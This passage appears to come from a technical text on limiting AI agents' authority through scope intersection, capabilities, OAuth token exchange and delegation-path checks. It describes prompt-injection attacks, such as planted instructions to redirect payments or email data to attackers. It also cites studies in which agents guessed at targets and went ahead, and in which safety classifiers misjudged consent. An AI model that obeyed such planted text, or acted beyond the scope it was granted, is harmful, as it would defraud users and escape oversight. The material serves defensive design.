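Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds prohibited combinations to the scope. When authority passes from one agent to the next, the permitted resources, actions and types of data shrink by intersection:

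*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ and *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂.

Delegation takes the union of the prohibited combinations, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂, so if the manager forbids combining confidential data with outside email, no subagent can drop that rule. Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more resources than the agent that delegated to it, as long as it also inherits the record of how much of the shared budget has been used.

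Muruaga tested this system by inserting an attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results don't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. In AgentDojo, attacks that send data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system, depending on the area of work, and the system stopped them all. The system also checks whether an action fits the declared task, which cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%. The agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

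However, the system doesn't check the details of each call. If the office prohibited combining confidential data with outside email, the system would refuse both the refund summary and the whole customer table, as the Most Restrictive Set algorithm does.

### Authority from two sources

Intersecting scopes is a response to the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

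The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using, so its effective scope was the union of the two.

Intersecting the compiler's permissions with the user's would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because users weren't supposed to change the statistics file either. Similarly, if an office agent kept an audit log that staff can't edit, intersecting its permissions with the manager's would stop it from writing to the log. The agent should therefore use the intersection when acting on the manager's behalf and its own authority only for its own duties.

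Hardy's company first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and the file's name alone would not grant access.

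In the refund chain, the manager's approval could give the agent a capability to send one message to the accountant. Even if the agent read a planted address in a refund record and treated it as genuine, the address would not give it permission to send anything there.

### Careful review, narrow credentials

Rating the whole refund chain as class 3 can mean that somebody reviews it more carefully, or that the agent gets class 3 credentials for the whole task. The worst-case rule requires only the more careful review. Granting the credentials for the whole task would violate the principle of least privilege.

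A gate can combine careful review of the whole chain with a narrow credential for each step. For example, a person could approve the plan before anything runs. The agent would then get read access to one policy page, then to last month's refunds, run the script without a network connection, and finally get permission to send one email.

The Ajar tests suggest how much the narrowness of a permission matters. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing standing order 7 to 1,200. An instruction planted in the same file tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect standing order 6 to an attacker's account. A permission that covers the tool without limiting its arguments allows both calls.

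Sharma and colleagues measured how many unneeded calls each gate allowed and how many planted attacks it would let through if the agent obeyed them. They also scored some simple rules for comparison.

| What the agent may do | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Attacks the gate would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100% | 609 of 609 |
| Use the necessary tools with any arguments | 35.5% | 99 of 609 |
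| Whatever Claude Code's auto mode allows | 30.1% | 74 of 581 |
| Whatever Progent allows | 10.3% | 34 of 609 |
| Make only the exact calls the task needs | 0.2% | 1 of 609 |

Giving the agent Class 3 credentials for every tool at every step would resemble the first row. Limiting the agent to the right tools removes almost two-thirds of the excess, and also limiting the arguments removes nearly all the rest. But nobody could match the last row in ordinary work, because Sharma and colleagues wrote its list from the tasks' known solutions. Auto mode's figures cover only the calls its agent made when prompted.

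Progent shows that a gate can narrow permissions as tool results come in. When Sharma and colleagues stopped it from updating its list of permitted calls after each result, the excess rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls that got through stayed about the same (90.2% with updates and 88.8% without). The updates therefore removed permissions that the tasks didn't need. A worst-case gate that issues all its credentials at the start can't narrow them in this way.

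### What an approval covers

An approval is also a delegation, so it needs a scope. For the refund email, the scope could set four limits:

| Limit | What the manager approves | What could go wrong without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The accountant's address in the firm's contacts | The agent uses an address from a refund record |
| Amount | The one-page text, with no attachments | The agent attaches the customer table |
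| Time | The next hour | The agent sends the summary after the figures have changed |
| Uses | One message | The agent sends it again after an unclear reply from the mail server |

A permission that names only the target isn't enough. In the rent example, Progent and AC4A let the agent set the correct standing order to 0 as well as to 1,200.

Many online services express such limits through OAuth, a family of standards for giving software restricted access to an account. The software receives a token, a piece of data it presents as proof of what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how a program can exchange one token for another that suits the next service, often with a narrower scope. The standard's first example is a token that works at one service for one minute.

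A token can still cover more than its user intended. If a program requests one token for several permissions and several services, it is asking for every permission at every service. Suppose the refund agent needs to read the customer database and update the refund ledger. A single token for reading and writing at both would also let it change customer records. Using one token to read the database and another to update the ledger would avoid this.

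Even a narrow scope usually covers a type of action rather than one specific action. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft internet standard, gives the example of fraudsters who use a hacked email account to get a payee's bank details changed. The change happens in a valid session, so checking the session doesn't catch it. The draft proposes that an approver digitally sign the exact action before it runs. This is the same idea as APPA's one-time approvals, but in a form that other organisations could check.

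A reviewer can easily stretch an approval beyond its scope. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined happened because the classifier misjudged consent, even though its instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. Sometimes the user had only approved a similar action earlier in the session. If a manager approves Monday's email to the accountant, a reviewer that reads approvals this loosely might also pass Tuesday's email with more data in it, but a program that compares the new call with the four limits would not.

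Vague instructions cause a similar problem, because the user leaves part of the scope unstated and the agent fills it in. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues varied how clearly each instruction described the action, the target and the possible damage, but kept the task the same. The table shows how often the agent, when it acted, did the right thing and nothing more.

| What varied | Safest wording | Riskiest wording |
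|---|---|---|
| How clearly the instruction identified the target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| How clearly it described the action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Whether a mistake could spread to shared systems | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Agents often worked out what to do from a vague description of the action, as long as there was only one possible target. When the target was unclear, they usually picked a plausible one and went ahead. They were hardly more cautious when a mistake could spread, acting in 64.0% of those runs compared with 65.5% when the damage would be contained.

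Some agents did ask the user: Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, but DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of its runs in Codex but 10.5% in another coding tool, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask. Stronger models might guess less, and the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions vague. Still, the results suggest that an approval should, above all, name the target.

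### Dividing a chain among agents

When several agents share a chain, each part can look less serious than the whole. Suppose one subagent queries the customer database and runs the script, and another sends the email. The first part is only class 2, so a worst-case gate that rated it separately would never prompt a person to review the query. The gate can avoid this by rating the whole task. As with sub-chains, it also has to carry data labels from one agent to the next.

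The gate can also lack the user's original request, because a subagent receives the delegating agent's instruction in place of the user's message. Suppose the manager asks to see the refund summary, and the office agent decides by itself to have the mail subagent send it to the accountant too. A classifier given only the subagent's session would treat the office agent's clear instruction to send the email as the user's request.

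Claude Code's auto mode therefore adds two checks when an agent uses a subagent, according to Anthropic. The classifier reviews the instruction at handoff, while it can still compare the instruction with the user's words, and can refuse the delegation. The subagent's calls then go through the usual checks. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews all the subagent's actions, in case planted text took control of the subagent partway through. If something looks wrong, the system still returns the results, but with a warning.

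For the refund email, the check at handover is much more useful than the check on return, because the email has already gone by the time the subagent returns. A warning then can only stop the office agent from relying on the results. Anthropic's published error rates don't separate these two checks from the rest of auto mode, so it isn't clear how often either one works.

Checking the final call more carefully can't replace the check at handover. *Same Action, Different Justification* describes a test using pairs of runs that end in the same irreversible action (same tool, target and details), but the user authorised the steps leading to it in only one run of each pair. Keyword filters couldn't tell the runs apart in any pair. A language model that saw the user's input and the action could do so for two of the five types of pair, where the user's wording revealed the answer. It failed on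 the other three, and when nobody could verify the chain of authority, it usually allowed the action.

*Same Action, Different Justification* also reports that three judge models scored close to zero on pairs that depended on delegated scope or on a verifiable chain. A better model is unlikely to fix this, because the information that distinguishes the two runs in each pair isn't in the call. The proposed gate receives a trusted record of where the request came from, what scope each agent had and whether the log is complete. It separated all five types of pair. This is expected, because the record contains the difference that the researchers built into each pair, so the result shows the value of the record more than how well the gate works.

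A valid delegation path doesn't make the content safe, either. Even if the manager properly authorised every step of the refund chain, the summary could still contain a wrong total or text that a customer planted. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of information came from. A gate needs both records to decide on a call, because an agent needs permission to use a tool such as a mailbox, and such a tool is also a source of untrusted text.

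### Subagents that have finished

The combined test covers only the agents on the path to a call, so it misses a subagent that has already returned its answer. Suppose the office agent asks a research subagent for the accountant's email address, the subagent returns a false one from a web page, and the office agent sends the email there. Authority for the email passes from the manager to the office agent, so the research subagent isn't on the path, even though it supplied the address.

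Abadi and Fournet, in *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), describe the same gap in ordinary software. Java and Microsoft's .NET gave a program only the rights shared by every piece of code still running, and ignored code that had finished. If trusted code called an untrusted function and then deleted a file, the function could have changed which file the trusted code deleted.

Abadi and Fournet instead make every piece of code that runs reduce the current rights, even after it has finished:

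new rights = old rights ∩ rights of the code now running.

If the untrusted function has no right to delete files, the trusted code loses that right too once the function has run. Rights under this rule fall as less trusted code takes part, whereas the session label can only rise as the agent reads data. In the refund chain, if the research subagent couldn't send email, the office agent would lose permission to send it after the subagent returned.

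The rule has the same drawback as label creep, because the agent would also lose permission to send emails unrelated to the address. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann later objected that history-based control is safe but can stop code that does have authority.

Abadi and Fournet allow for this by letting code explicitly restore its rights, up to its original limit. An office shouldn't let the agent decide when to restore its own rights, because it may already be relying on the false address. A fixed program could restore the permission after checking that the address is in the firm's approved contacts.

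### Keeping the whole path in view

To apply the combined test, the gate needs a reliable record of every delegation. OAuth token exchange provides only part of that record. If the office agent impersonates the manager, the mail server receives a token that identifies only her. If the agent acts as her delegate, the token identifies both and can also list the agents that held the authority earlier.

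But Jones and colleagues specify that a service must not use those earlier agents in its access decisions. When the mail subagent presents its token, the mail server bases its decision on the manager and the subagent. It ignores the office agent, whose class 2 ceiling was the reason to refuse. The ceiling can still work if the server that issued the subagent's token has already applied it. The standard permits this but leaves the policy to each organisation.

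Two draft standards from 2026 try to fill the gap. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards don't give different types of token a consistent way to represent agents that act for users. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose common rules for preserving and checking the path as one token replaces another.

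*AgentCap* (2026) describes a gate that checks the whole delegation path before a tool call runs. Each agent signs the grant it passes on, and the gate works back from the last agent to the original authority. At every link, it checks that the signature is valid and that the new grant stays within the previous one and has not been withdrawn. The call can run only if every link is valid at that moment, and the gate never relies on an earlier check.

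This matters if the manager withdraws the office agent's authority while the mail subagent is waiting to send the summary. AgentCap would find the broken link and refuse the email. Under token exchange, withdrawing the first token doesn't automatically cancel the one that replaced it, so the subagent might still be able to send the email until its own token expires.
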